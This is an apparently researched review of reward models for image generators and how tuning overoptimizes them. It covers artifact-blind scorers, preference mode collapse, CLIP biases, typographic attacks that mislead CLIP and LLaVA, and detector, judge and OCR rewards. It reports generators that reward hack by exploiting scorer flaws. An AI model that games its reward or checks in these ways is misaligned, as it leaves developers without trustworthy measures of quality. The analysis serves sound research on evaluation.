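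Random guessing on 202 pairs would usually score between about 43% and 57%. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range, so this test gives no sign that they can recognize artifacts. Aesthetic Score picked the clean image in only 42% of pairs, low enough to suggest that it rewards something the flawed images had more of, perhaps colour or ornament. If so, training on it could encourage artifacts.

Grounding DINO instead gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and scored the clean one higher in 46 of the other 59. Such a detector mostly misses the damage, so training against it does little to discourage warped objects that remain identifiable. For the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", Grounding DINO gave both images 0.4 and ORM gave both 1.0, while HPS scored the flawed image slightly higher, at 0.3362 against 0.3293 for the clean one.

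### Building a reward that penalizes artifacts

The last row of the table, ArtifactReward, is Hong and colleagues' attempt to fill this gap. They gave an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a picture and a yes-or-no question about whether it contained unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the share of probability that the model puts on "no":

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

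They left the model's weights alone and improved the question, using about 200 generated images labelled as clean or flawed:

1. Put the current question to the model for every labelled image and collect the images it gets wrong.
2. Have a language model examine samples of these errors, explain what the wording missed, and propose new versions of the question.
3. Score the old and new versions by the log-probability they give to the correct labels, keep the best few, and repeat.

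The search turned a one-line question into instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. Because the method changes only the wording, it can work with far fewer labels than training a preference model. The accuracy of 0.80 would be too high if the test pairs overlapped with the images used in the search, so training a generator with the new reward is a more useful test.

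Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training raised Janus-Pro-1B's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.4515 to 0.5760. The aesthetic score fell from 0.6115 to 0.5470, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour. Agreement with the prompt hardly changed, rising from 0.2960 to 0.3000. Adding ArtifactReward to each of the other reward combinations also improved realism.

The case for adding ArtifactReward is stronger for the larger Janus-Pro-7B, which Hong and colleagues trained the same way. HPS training raised the small model's realism, but it lowered the 7B model's from 0.5470 to 0.4745 while raising its aesthetic score from 0.5528 to 0.6530. The untuned 7B model was already more realistic than the small model after HPS training, so it had more realism to lose. Adding ArtifactReward to the training raised the 7B model's realism to 0.6605.

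However, WISE uses GPT-4o as its grader, which may make some of the same errors as the vision-language model behind ArtifactReward. Human ratings of the same images would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Preference mode collapse

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines *preference mode collapse* as a form of reward hacking in which a generator converges on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs, such as images that all share one style or are all overexposed. The paper attributes this to biases in the reward model, though maximizing an unbiased score would also reduce diversity.

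To measure the collapse, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts with 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

- **Faces.** Prompts ask for people of different ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between pairs. Lower is better.
- **Style.** Prompts name 27 art styles. For each generated image, a program finds the painting with the closest style in a large collection, then estimates what share of the collection such matches would eventually reach. Dividing by the same estimate for real paintings gives the score.
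- **Layout.** For several images from one prompt, a detector locates the objects. The score is one minus the average overlap between their positions.
- **Tone.** Prompts ask for different saturation, contrast and brightness. The score adds up the standard deviations of these three properties across the images.

Most of these tests vary the prompt, whereas the usual diversity measure repeats one prompt with new starting noise. A poor result can therefore mean that the generator doesn't follow the prompt, as when someone asks for a dim, low-key photograph and gets the standard bright one.

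Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with four methods, including SRPO, which Shen and colleagues introduced, and their own D²-Align:

| Generator | HPS-v2.1 | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
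| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest HPS score but lost about three quarters of the untuned model's style coverage. When 20 evaluators chose which model best delivered the requested variety of tone, they picked untuned FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

D²-Align (Directional Decoupling Alignment) changes the reward. Chen and colleagues noticed that HPS gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture made for a prompt about minimalism. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt before scoring lowered the score. They then looked for a correction that did not depend on hand-picked words.

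HPS compares a vector for the picture with a vector $e$ for the prompt. D²-Align learns a direction $b$ in the space of prompt vectors, shifts the prompt both ways along it, and extrapolates:

$$e_\pm=\mathrm{normalize}(e\pm b),\qquad \tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-),\qquad \omega=1.5$$

The corrected reward compares the picture with $\tilde e$ instead of $e$. The researchers first freeze the generator and adjust $b$ for 3,000 steps to maximize the scores of the untuned generator's pictures. They then freeze $b$ and train the generator on the corrected reward for 20 steps. The first stage may work because it ties high scores to features that the untuned generator's pictures already have, which would leave less to gain from an extreme style.

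D²-Align scored better than untuned FLUX on all four kinds of variety and still raised HPS. In a separate test on 100 prompts, 20 evaluators chose its picture as the best of five 48.2% of the time, against 20% by chance. The comparison is uneven, though, because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps and D²-Align for only 20. SRPO also trained for 20 steps and largely avoided the collapse, so short training or a different algorithm may account for part of D²-Align's advantage.

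A better-controlled experiment kept DanceGRPO's settings and replaced only its reward with the corrected one. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and the tone score from 0.259 to 0.437, both above untuned FLUX. GenEval recovered from 0.522 to 0.641, close to the untuned 0.663. The correction itself therefore accounts for much of the improvement. It also removed most of DanceGRPO's HPS gain, lowering the score from 0.361 to 0.319. Since variety and accuracy recovered so much at the same time, much of that gain probably never reflected better pictures.

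## Rewards built on CLIP features

The aesthetic predictor, CLIP similarity and PickScore, like HPS, all score a picture from its CLIP vector, so a fault that doesn't change this vector cannot lower any of the scores. A feature that moves the vector in a direction one of them rewards raises that score, whether or not people like the feature.

### From picture to vector

CLIP's image encoder first shrinks the picture, to 224 by 224 pixels in the standard versions. A 512 by 512 picture loses about four fifths of its pixels, along with much of the texture of skin or fabric. The encoder then turns the smaller picture into a vector $f(x)$, which has 768 numbers in the widely used ViT-L/14 version. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into a vector $e(c)$ of the same length.

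OpenAI trained the two encoders on 400 million captioned images from the internet, according to *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025). Training pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions in the batch. This preserves whatever helps match images with captions, but does little to make the encoder preserve anything else. Few captions mention that a hand has five fingers, so a hand with six may get nearly the same vector. That would help explain why HPS did little better than guessing when Hong and colleagues tested it on warped bodies and objects.

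### Aesthetic predictors have one target for every prompt

The LAION aesthetic predictor passes $f(x)$ to a small model fitted to human ratings. Black and colleagues describe this as a linear model, while *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a network with several layers. The linear version is easier to analyse:

$$r(x)=w\cdot f(x)+b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from the ratings, and the prompt isn't an input. If every image vector has length 1, the score is highest when $f(x)$ points in the same direction as $w$. That direction is the same for "cat" and "spider", so a picture whose vector points close to it gets a high score under either prompt. A network with several layers has a more complicated maximum, but it doesn't use the prompt either.

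Although the reward does nothing to preserve prompt-following, a tuned generator usually keeps drawing the requested animal for a while because it still receives the prompt and learned to follow it before tuning.

Black's group and Clark and colleagues both trained their generators on the same 45 animal names. Black's group then tested their generator on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as toasters. Training had raised the aesthetic score for these too, though less for the objects. This suggests that the generator had learned a general look rather than a separate improvement for each animal.

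Clark and colleagues also searched for a prompt that would raise the score without training. Their best prompt asked for a "stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal in cinematic, golden-hour light. A user could add that wording to a prompt for any animal, and reward training can build a similar look into the generator's weights.

Reward backpropagation leads to overoptimization quickly. DDPO, a policy-gradient method, reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. That figure comes from a rerun Black's group did for Clark and colleagues because the original aesthetic reward had a bug. DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward, maximized the score more than 200 times faster. Its small-scale runs took 2,000 steps of four images each, or about an hour and a half on four TPU chips. The generator then collapsed to near-identical pictures.

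Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units each time it runs. This was meant to stop the generator from relying on a few features that happened to score well. The pictures still collapsed, even with dropout rates as high as 95%.

The linear model suggests why. Suppose dropout acts on the inputs, and let $m_i$ be 1 if input $i$ stays on and 0 if it is off, with a dropout rate of $p$. Standard dropout divides the surviving inputs by $1-p$ to compensate for the missing ones, so the average score is

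$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \frac{m_i}{1-p}\,w_i f_i(x)\Big]=\sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

which is the score without dropout, apart from the constant. Each individual score is noisier, but over many training steps the noise averages out and the same picture still wins. The equality is only approximate for a network with several layers. Even there, dropout doesn't make the score depend on the prompt or on the other pictures in the batch.

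Their other fix, the diversity bonus that made pictures overly stylized, did make the reward depend on the other pictures, but it compared pictures within a batch regardless of their prompts. With 45 prompts drawn at random, only about one pair in 45 would show the same animal, so most of the bonus did nothing to make one picture of a wolf differ from another.

### CLIP similarity

CLIP similarity, or the CLIP score, brings the prompt back in. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

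$$r(x,c)=\frac{f(x)\cdot e(c)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|e(c)\|}$$

Each prompt now has its own target, so the same picture can't score highest for both "wolf" and "toaster". But the score measures only how well the picture's vector matches the caption's, and a badly drawn picture can match a caption well. This is consistent with the raccoon run, where the CLIP score rose while the images got worse. Clark and colleagues explored this reward only briefly and showed the result for a single prompt.

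Kim and colleagues saw the same decline in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They tuned it separately on CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore, and with excessive training the sample images lost both quality and agreement with the prompt. The loss of agreement is more surprising for CLIP, since its score is supposed to measure agreement.

In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large using CLIP similarity as the reward. Its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13, which they call a crash. Even for prompts that ask for a single object, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.38. Their results tables don't give the crashed generator's CLIP score, so the cause could be overoptimization or unstable training.

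Shen and colleagues used CLIP similarity as a reward with their method, SRPO, and reported somewhat better realism and detail, with no reward hacking. The gains were smaller than with PickScore or HPSv2.1, which they attribute to CLIP not being trained on human preferences. SRPO's short training runs may also have limited overoptimization.

### Adversarial features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Clark and colleagues trained a generator to produce such inputs, using ResNet-50, an image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The prompt named one animal, such as "mouse", and the reward was the log of the probability that the classifier gave to another:

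$$r(x)=\log p(\text{cat}\mid x)$$

The generator mostly kept the shape of the mouse and added cat-like texture, although it could have earned this reward by drawing a cat. Prompts for a bear and a dog gave similar results. Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier depends more on texture than on shape, as earlier research had found.

In ordinary photographs, cat fur nearly always comes with a cat's shape, so a classifier that looks mainly at fur makes few mistakes. Reward training breaks the link between fur and shape, because the generator can raise its score by changing only the fur. Similarly, if a reward model has learned to associate quality with glossy highlights, training could add highlights without improving anything else.

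The textures are also easy to see, whereas many adversarial examples rely on pixel changes too small for people to notice. This is probably because the generator can only produce what it has learned to, which includes fur but not precise pixel noise. The experiment was designed to cause a mistake and used a classifier instead of CLIP, so it can't show how often CLIP-based rewards lead to adversarial features.

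### Typographic attacks

CLIP can also mistake a written word for the thing it names. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) placed the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat. CLIP then gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They called this a typographic attack.

Their explanation involves individual units in CLIP that respond to a concept in several forms, including pictures and written words. Such a unit can become active when the word or a related symbol appears without the object. The news site The Decoder reported that CLIP classified a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs covered the picture.

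Captions often repeat words visible in a picture, such as the name on a shop front, so recognizing text helps CLIP match images with captions. This ability becomes a weakness when the words and the objects disagree. A generator trained to maximize CLIP similarity could in principle raise its score by writing the prompt across the picture.

### The turtles

Black and colleagues found such lettering in practice, although their reward compared the prompt with LLaVA's description of the picture rather than using CLIP similarity. When the generator drew "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, LLaVA interpreted the text as the number of animals, which they call a typographic attack. DDPO gave the generator no gradient towards lettering. Presumably some early samples contained letter-like marks and scored slightly better, and training then made such marks more common.

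LLaVA uses OpenAI's CLIP image encoder, which is an obvious possible cause. According to *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, LLaVA is expected to inherit CLIP's weakness to typographic attacks. Black and colleagues didn't test the encoder separately, but a later benchmark provides some evidence about its role.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects beside sticky notes with an unrelated word, such as "taxi" next to a clock. They made a clean version of each of the 1,162 photographs by covering the writing with the note's colour. Every model then had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would be right half the time.

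| Model | Correct without the word (%) | Correct with the word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in these LLaVA models | 99.22 | 33.85 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50 | 58.43 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.88 | 58.00 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97 | 84.85 |

On its own, the encoder matched the picture to the written word about two thirds of the time. LLaVA models with the same encoder did better, and the largest, with 34 billion parameters, was right nearly 85% of the time. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to recognize most of the objects, and the largest model used that information much better than the smaller ones.

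*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by changing the text given to CLIP. CLIP avoided the error almost entirely when the options included answers such as "an image of a stingray with the word 'tape player' written on it". A more detailed question also helped LLaVA. The encoder's features captured both the animal and the lettering, but each short label described only one of them.

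CLIP's encoder therefore probably contributed to the turtle case, but doesn't fully explain it. Black and colleagues used an earlier LLaVA model than those in the table, and their task was different. Eight turtles may give much weaker visual evidence against "six" than a clock gives against "taxi", because CLIP-based models count poorly.

The reward formula may have contributed too. To compare LLaVA's description with the prompt, Black and colleagues used the recall version of BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning:

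$$R=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i\in c}\ \max_{j\in d}\ u_i\cdot v_j$$

Here $u_i$ is a vector for word $i$ of the prompt $c$, and $v_j$ is a vector for word $j$ of the description $d$. The formula finds the closest word in the description for each word in the prompt, then averages these similarities. It doesn't directly penalize extra words in the description. If LLaVA had correctly described eight turtles under the words "six turtles", both words of the prompt would still have had a close match, so the lettering could have earned a high reward without causing a miscount.

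Researchers could separate these causes by painting over the lettering, as Westerhoff and colleagues did with their sticky notes, and asking LLaVA for a new description. If LLaVA then wrote "eight", the lettering had misled it, but if it still wrote "six", it had probably miscounted the turtles.

Developers can also make the encoder itself less sensitive to text in images. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one CLIP design that differed only in training data. The models' accuracy on the attacked photographs ranged from 68% to 92%. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the parts of CLIP responsible for its sensitivity to text and suppresses them without retraining. A reward model with such an encoder should be harder to fool with text, but it might be worse at checking whether a shop sign has the right name.

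### Encoders fine-tuned on human choices

HPSv2 and PickScore keep CLIP's two-vector design but adjust the encoders to match people's choices. For HPSv2, annotators compared images that various generators had made from the same prompt, with instructions to consider how well each image matched the prompt. The dataset has 798,000 choices on about 434,000 pairs of images.

In models of this kind, a standard formula turns the scores of two images into a predicted choice:

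$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid c)=\frac{e^{s(x_1,c)}}{e^{s(x_1,c)}+e^{s(x_2,c)}},\qquad s(x,c)=\frac{f(x)\cdot e(c)}{\tau}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers image $x_1$ to $x_2$ for prompt $c$, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. Training adjusts the encoders to make the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible.

A choice between two pictures doesn't show why a person preferred one, or how much of a good quality would be too much. If people usually pick the more colourful of two rather dull pictures, the encoder can learn to score colourful pictures higher. Unless the dataset also contains garish pictures that people rejected, the encoder has little data from which to learn when there is too much colour. A generator trained to raise the score can then produce pictures more colourful than any in the dataset, and the score may keep rising.

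Preference models use the prompt, but part of their score may work much like an aesthetic predictor. Let $m$ be the average of the prompt vectors, and write each one as $e(c)=m+d_c$. Then

$$f(x)\cdot e(c)=f(x)\cdot m+f(x)\cdot d_c$$

The first term is the same for every prompt. A generator can raise it by giving all its pictures the same favoured look, while the second term keeps the subject roughly right. This may be why optimising for preference models often produces a stock style instead of the same picture for every prompt. The formula doesn't show how large the first term is in PickScore or HPSv2.

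Clark and colleagues' HPSv2 scores weakly suggest that tuning pushed images toward a shared style. Before tuning, Stable Diffusion scored slightly higher on photograph prompts (0.2727) than on painting prompts (0.2666). After training with DRaFT-LV, it scored higher on paintings (0.3560) than on photographs (0.3480). A painterly look spreading to every prompt would explain this reversal, but photographs may also just have less room to improve on HPSv2.

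ImageReward is built on BLIP rather than CLIP. BLIP processes the words of the prompt together with the features of the image, and a small network turns the result into a score. The score can therefore reflect details that would be lost if the image were reduced to a single vector. This may partly explain why ImageReward recognized artifacts better than HPS in the test by Hong and colleagues.

Generators can still overoptimize ImageReward. Black's group trained on it with four prompts and used the aesthetic predictor as a check. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images, which they interpreted as mild overoptimization. The check is weak for this prompt because the aesthetic predictor doesn't measure whether the number of wolves is right, so a less attractive picture could still match the prompt better.

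Ba and colleagues compared all three preference models on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which already followed prompts well. HPSv2 mostly changed the tone of the pictures, while ImageReward changed almost nothing. PickScore added detail but distorted style and colour. With PickScore as the reward, the generator's GenEval score for correct colours fell from 0.80 to 0.74, and its score for giving the right colour to the right object fell from 0.55 to 0.48.

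### Do these scorers mark down richer pictures?

Ba and colleagues also argue that CLIP- and BLIP-based scorers are biased against detail. They had a language model write more elaborate versions of simple prompts, generated pictures from both, and scored all the pictures against the simple prompt. On average, pictures from the elaborate prompts scored lower on CLIP, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and a BLIP matching score. They call this the scoring paradox because they consider the richer pictures better.

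They explain it by treating the CLIP score as a ratio of information:

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)\big)}}$$

Here $I(t)$ is the information in the prompt, $I(v;t)$ is the information the picture shares with it, and $I(v\mid t)$ is the rest of the picture's information. For a prompt with 10 units of information, a plain picture that shares 8 of them and adds 8 others scores $8/\sqrt{160}\approx0.63$. A richer picture that shares 9 but adds 27 scores only $9/\sqrt{360}\approx0.47$, although it covers the prompt better.

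CLIP doesn't compute these quantities, so the formula is more of an analogy than a derivation. The idea makes sense for content that a caption might mention. If someone asks for "a dog" and the picture also has a castle and a sunset, the image's vector will probably move away from the vector for "a dog". Adding detail to the dog's fur may hardly move it.

The measured drops vary a lot. The CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and the BLIP matching score from 0.831 to 0.757, but PickScore fell only from 22.034 to 22.012. For comparison, training on PickScore raised that score to 22.719, a change about 30 times larger. HPSv2 fell by 0.001. The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, rose from 6.555 to 6.780.

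Another test by Ba and colleagues further weakens their claim about preference models. They compared rich pictures with pictures that people had preferred in an existing dataset. PickScore scored the rich picture higher in 75% of pairs and HPSv2 in 72%, compared with 53% for CLIP. The bias against rich pictures therefore looks real, but it seems to be mostly a problem for scorers without preference training. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that training a generator on HPSv2 and PickScore together made its pictures more detailed.

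Ba and colleagues ranked the rich pictures highest in this dataset by rule, not from human judgments, then trained two new scorers partly on that ranking. One, called ICT, measures how fully a picture contains what the prompt describes, with a ceiling so that extra detail is not penalized. The other, HP, rates the picture alone. Both ranked the rich picture first in every test pair, which mainly shows that they had learned the rule behind the labels. On the pairs that people had judged, ICT and HP were right about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore.

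The human test of the tuned generators is more convincing. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, and the generator tuned on HP beat the untuned one 71% of the time and the PickScore-tuned one 62% of the time. HP still has the aesthetic predictor's basic flaw. It ignores the prompt, so the same picture would score highest for every request. Ba and colleagues also tuned a generator on HP multiplied by ICT, which should reduce this problem, and it beat the PickScore-tuned generator 71% of the time.

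### Newer scorers

The older scorers remain in use. *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) describes a set of scores that includes CLIP similarity, the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore. It uses a weighted reward to decide which of two images is preferred, so any bias in the heavily weighted scores ends up in the preference labels.

HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2, replaces CLIP with a vision-language model. If the results of Westerhoff and colleagues carry over, lettering in an image should mislead the reward less when the language model is large enough. The change is less likely to remove the bias toward strong colour or a stock style, because HPSv3, like HPSv2, learns from people's choices between pairs of images. A fair test would tune one generator on HPSv2 and another on HPSv3 with the same settings, and have people rate the images throughout both runs.

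## Detectors, question answering and vision-language judges as rewards

CLIP-based scores measure object counts and positions poorly, so researchers who want a generator to follow its prompt often choose a reward that checks the image's contents more directly. They can run an object detector and check its output against the prompt, have a model answer questions drawn from the prompt, or ask a vision-language judge whether the image matches the prompt and use the probability of "yes" as the reward. All three methods work with a templated prompt such as "a photo of a bird above a scissors".

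### Finding the bird and the scissors

The best-known detector-based score comes from *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). Its 553 prompts are built from six templates, which ask for a single object, two different objects, two to four of the same object, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given position, or two objects in different colours. The object names come from the 80 categories of MS COCO, a dataset of labelled photographs on which the detector was also trained.

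For the bird prompt, the score takes three steps:

1. The detector draws a box around each object it recognizes and gives it a confidence. GenEval keeps objects with a confidence above 0.3.
2. GenEval checks that at least one bird and one pair of scissors remain.
3. It compares the centres of the two boxes. With $y$ measured downwards from the top of the picture and $h$ the height of a box, the bird counts as above the scissors if

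$$y_{\text{bird}}<y_{\text{scissors}}-0.1\,(h_{\text{bird}}+h_{\text{scissors}})$$

The picture then passes or fails as a whole. Ghosh and colleagues added the margin because people do not see merged objects as one above the other, but the margin is small. Suppose the bird's box is 160 pixels tall with its centre at 310, and the scissors' box is 120 pixels tall with its centre at 380. The centres need to be 28 pixels apart and are 70 apart, so the picture passes. Yet the bird's box reaches down to 390 and the scissors' box starts at 320, so the bird could cover more than half the height of the scissors.

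Extra objects don't make an image fail either, except on counting prompts. An image with three books and two laptops passes for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop".

GenEval works fairly well as a test of ordinary generators. Ghosh and colleagues collected five human annotations for each of 1,200 images, two thirds of them generated and the rest retrieved from the web. GenEval's judgments matched the annotators' 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. Most of the errors they describe involve images whose objects are hard to detect. The detector can put overlapping objects of the same kind in one box, and it makes mistakes on clip art because it was trained on photographs. On counting prompts it reported too many objects, so the researchers raised the confidence threshold to 0.9.

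These errors matter more once GenEval becomes a reward. A generator can raise its score by spacing objects apart, avoiding unusual drawing styles and making every object clear enough to detect with high confidence, even if people would have accepted the original picture. The background, lighting and anatomy can deteriorate without lowering the score as long as the detector still finds the objects. GenEval can count the people in a picture, for example, but not the fingers on their hands.

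Grounding DINO searches for whatever objects a text names instead of a fixed list of 80. It still only locates objects, so an image of a bird with a twisted wing can receive the full reward.

### Questions drawn from the prompt

Question answering can cover prompts that don't fit a detector's categories. In the Davidsonian Scene Graph method, a language model breaks the prompt into small yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answers them by looking at the picture. The bird prompt gives three:

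- Is there a bird?
- Is there a pair of scissors?
- Is the bird above the scissors?

The method also records which questions depend on others. The question about position makes sense only if both objects are present, so a "yes" to it doesn't count when the bird is missing. The share of questions answered "yes" can serve as the reward. A picture with the bird below the scissors gets two thirds, whereas GenEval would give it zero.

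Partial credit can also make the penalty for a mistake small. If a long prompt produces ten questions, getting one relation wrong lowers the reward by only a tenth, and a generator may gain more by making the other nine answers more certain than by fixing the relation.

The larger problem is that questions drawn from the prompt miss features the prompt leaves unstated. People who ask for a bird don't specify that it should have one head, so the questions won't mention heads, and the generator can get such features wrong without losing reward. Developers can add a standing question about visible faults, much as Hong and colleagues did with ArtifactReward, but that covers only the faults the answering model can detect. The answers can also be wrong, as when LLaVA counted six turtles in a picture of eight.

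### The probability of "yes"

A vision-language judge can skip the list and answer one question about the whole prompt. VQAScore asks whether the picture shows the text and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Many judges work in a similar way. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities of the two answers, a common form of the reward is

$$r=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\log p_{\text{yes}}-\log p_{\text{no}}$$

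This reward can take any value between 0 and 1, so in principle it can register small faults. In practice it flattens out near both ends, because its slope is

$$\frac{dr}{dz}=r(1-r)$$

The slope is 0.25 when $r$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $r$ is 0.99. Suppose damage to a clean picture lowers $z$ from 9 to 7. This is a noticeable drop in the judge's confidence, but the reward falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9991.

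Hong and colleagues' training runs used ORM, a model fine-tuned to judge how well an image matches its prompt. Two of the image pairs they published show that ORM's score can depend very little on whether the image is damaged.

| Prompt | Picture | Grounding DINO | ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bird above a scissors | clean | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| a bird above a scissors | with artifacts | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| a handbag left of a toaster | clean | 0.9 | 0.6027 |
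| a handbag left of a toaster | with artifacts | 0.9 | 1.0 |

On the bird prompt, the detector gave both pictures full marks for matching the prompt and the judge gave both zero, so neither score would push a generator towards the clean picture. On the handbag prompt, the judge's score would push it towards the damaged one. These examples are hand-picked, but ORM also gave tied scores on most of the full set of pairs.

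Scores for prompt agreement don't always rise together either. VQAScore did not rise consistently in any of Hong and colleagues' training runs, even those that raised the detector's score or ORM's, so part of those gains was probably specific to the score used in training.

### GenEval up, PickScore down

In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a held-out preference score when a detector supplies the reward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with a policy-gradient method and evaluated it on prompts kept out of training.

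| Score | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| PickScore | 22.67 | 22.28 |

PickScore rose at first but fell late in the run, ending 0.39 below where it started. If these scores are on the scale PickScore uses to predict choices, a gap of 0.39 means a person would pick the tuned generator's picture about 40% of the time. This is a modest loss, as Lee and colleagues also say.

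They argue that the GenEval gain did not come from reward hacking, because CLIP similarity, which they had not trained on, also rose, and the tuned generator did well on all six kinds of prompt. They attribute the fall in PickScore to the fact that it reflects aesthetics as well as prompt agreement, while GenEval favours simple, unambiguous pictures that its detector can easily recognize.

The argument is convincing for most of the gain, because it's hard to see how detector errors alone could take a generator from putting objects in the right position 24% of the time to 98%. But the rise in CLIP similarity is weaker evidence. Ba and colleagues found that CLIP similarity falls when a picture contains detail the prompt didn't mention, so removing the background could raise both CLIP similarity and the GenEval score. The part of the GenEval gain that came from making objects easier to detect,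 but not more correct, would still be reward hacking.

The late stage counts as overoptimization if PickScore is the gold measure, because PickScore fell while GenEval continued to improve. It may not count if the developers care only about getting the right objects in the right places. Lee and colleagues say that their changes to the training method do not eliminate reward hacking.

### Rendered text

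Generators often misspell the words on signs and posters, so developers also train them on a score from optical character recognition, software that reads text from images. Liu and colleagues used such a reward in Flow-GRPO. It compares the text the software reads with the text the prompt requested:

$$r=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{N_{\text{edit}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Here $N_{\text{edit}}$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters requested. If the prompt asks for a bakery sign with the words "FRESH BREAD" and the sign reads "FRESH BRED", one of the 11 characters (counting the space) is missing, so the reward is about 0.91.

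The reward formula doesn't include the bakery, so black letters on a blank background would get the full reward, as would correct words floating in front of the shop instead of on its sign. A generator can probably also increase its reward by making letters larger, plainer and higher in contrast than the scene calls for, since these are easier to read. If the text-recognition software tends to correct a malformed letter from the letters around it, fixing that letter would add little to the reward.

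Extra text in the picture affects the score only if the comparison uses the software's full output. A version that only searches the output for the requested words would ignore any other text.

### Larger judges

A better judge should leave fewer errors to exploit. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, tested this at ByteDance with vision-language judges of five sizes, from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. Each judge sees the prompt, two pictures and a list of criteria, then answers whether one picture is better than the other. The reward is the probability of "yes":

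$$r=P(\text{yes}\mid x_1,x_2,c,i)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the pictures, $c$ is the prompt and $i$ is the instruction. To get a strong picture to compare against, the researchers generate up to 16 candidates with the generator as it was before reward tuning, and the judge compares them in pairs to find the best. They then tune the generator by reward backpropagation.

They used the judges to tune FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's own Seedream 3.0. Human evaluators checked whether the pictures showed the key elements of 240 prompts, and the results are scored out of 100. The table also gives each judge's accuracy at predicting people's choices in public datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

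| Judge | Accuracy (%) | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.10 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.59 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.92 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.94 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.90 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger judges gave better prompt agreement, though the difference was much bigger for Seedream than for FLUX. Scores on GenEval, which wasn't the training reward, also rose, from 0.66 to 0.75 for FLUX and from 0.69 to 0.79 for Seedream, so the gains don't seem to depend on quirks of the judge. For video, evaluators compared ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 before and after tuning. The share who found the tuned version better, minus the share who found it worse, was 28% with the smallest judge and 49% with the largest.

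Wu and colleagues go further and claim that large judges resist reward hacking. Their evidence is that rewards bunched together early in training with the 1-billion- and 2-billion-parameter judges, but stayed widely spread until late in training with the 26-billion-parameter judge. The researchers interpret a narrow spread as mode collapse, in which the generator makes uniform pictures that all score highly.

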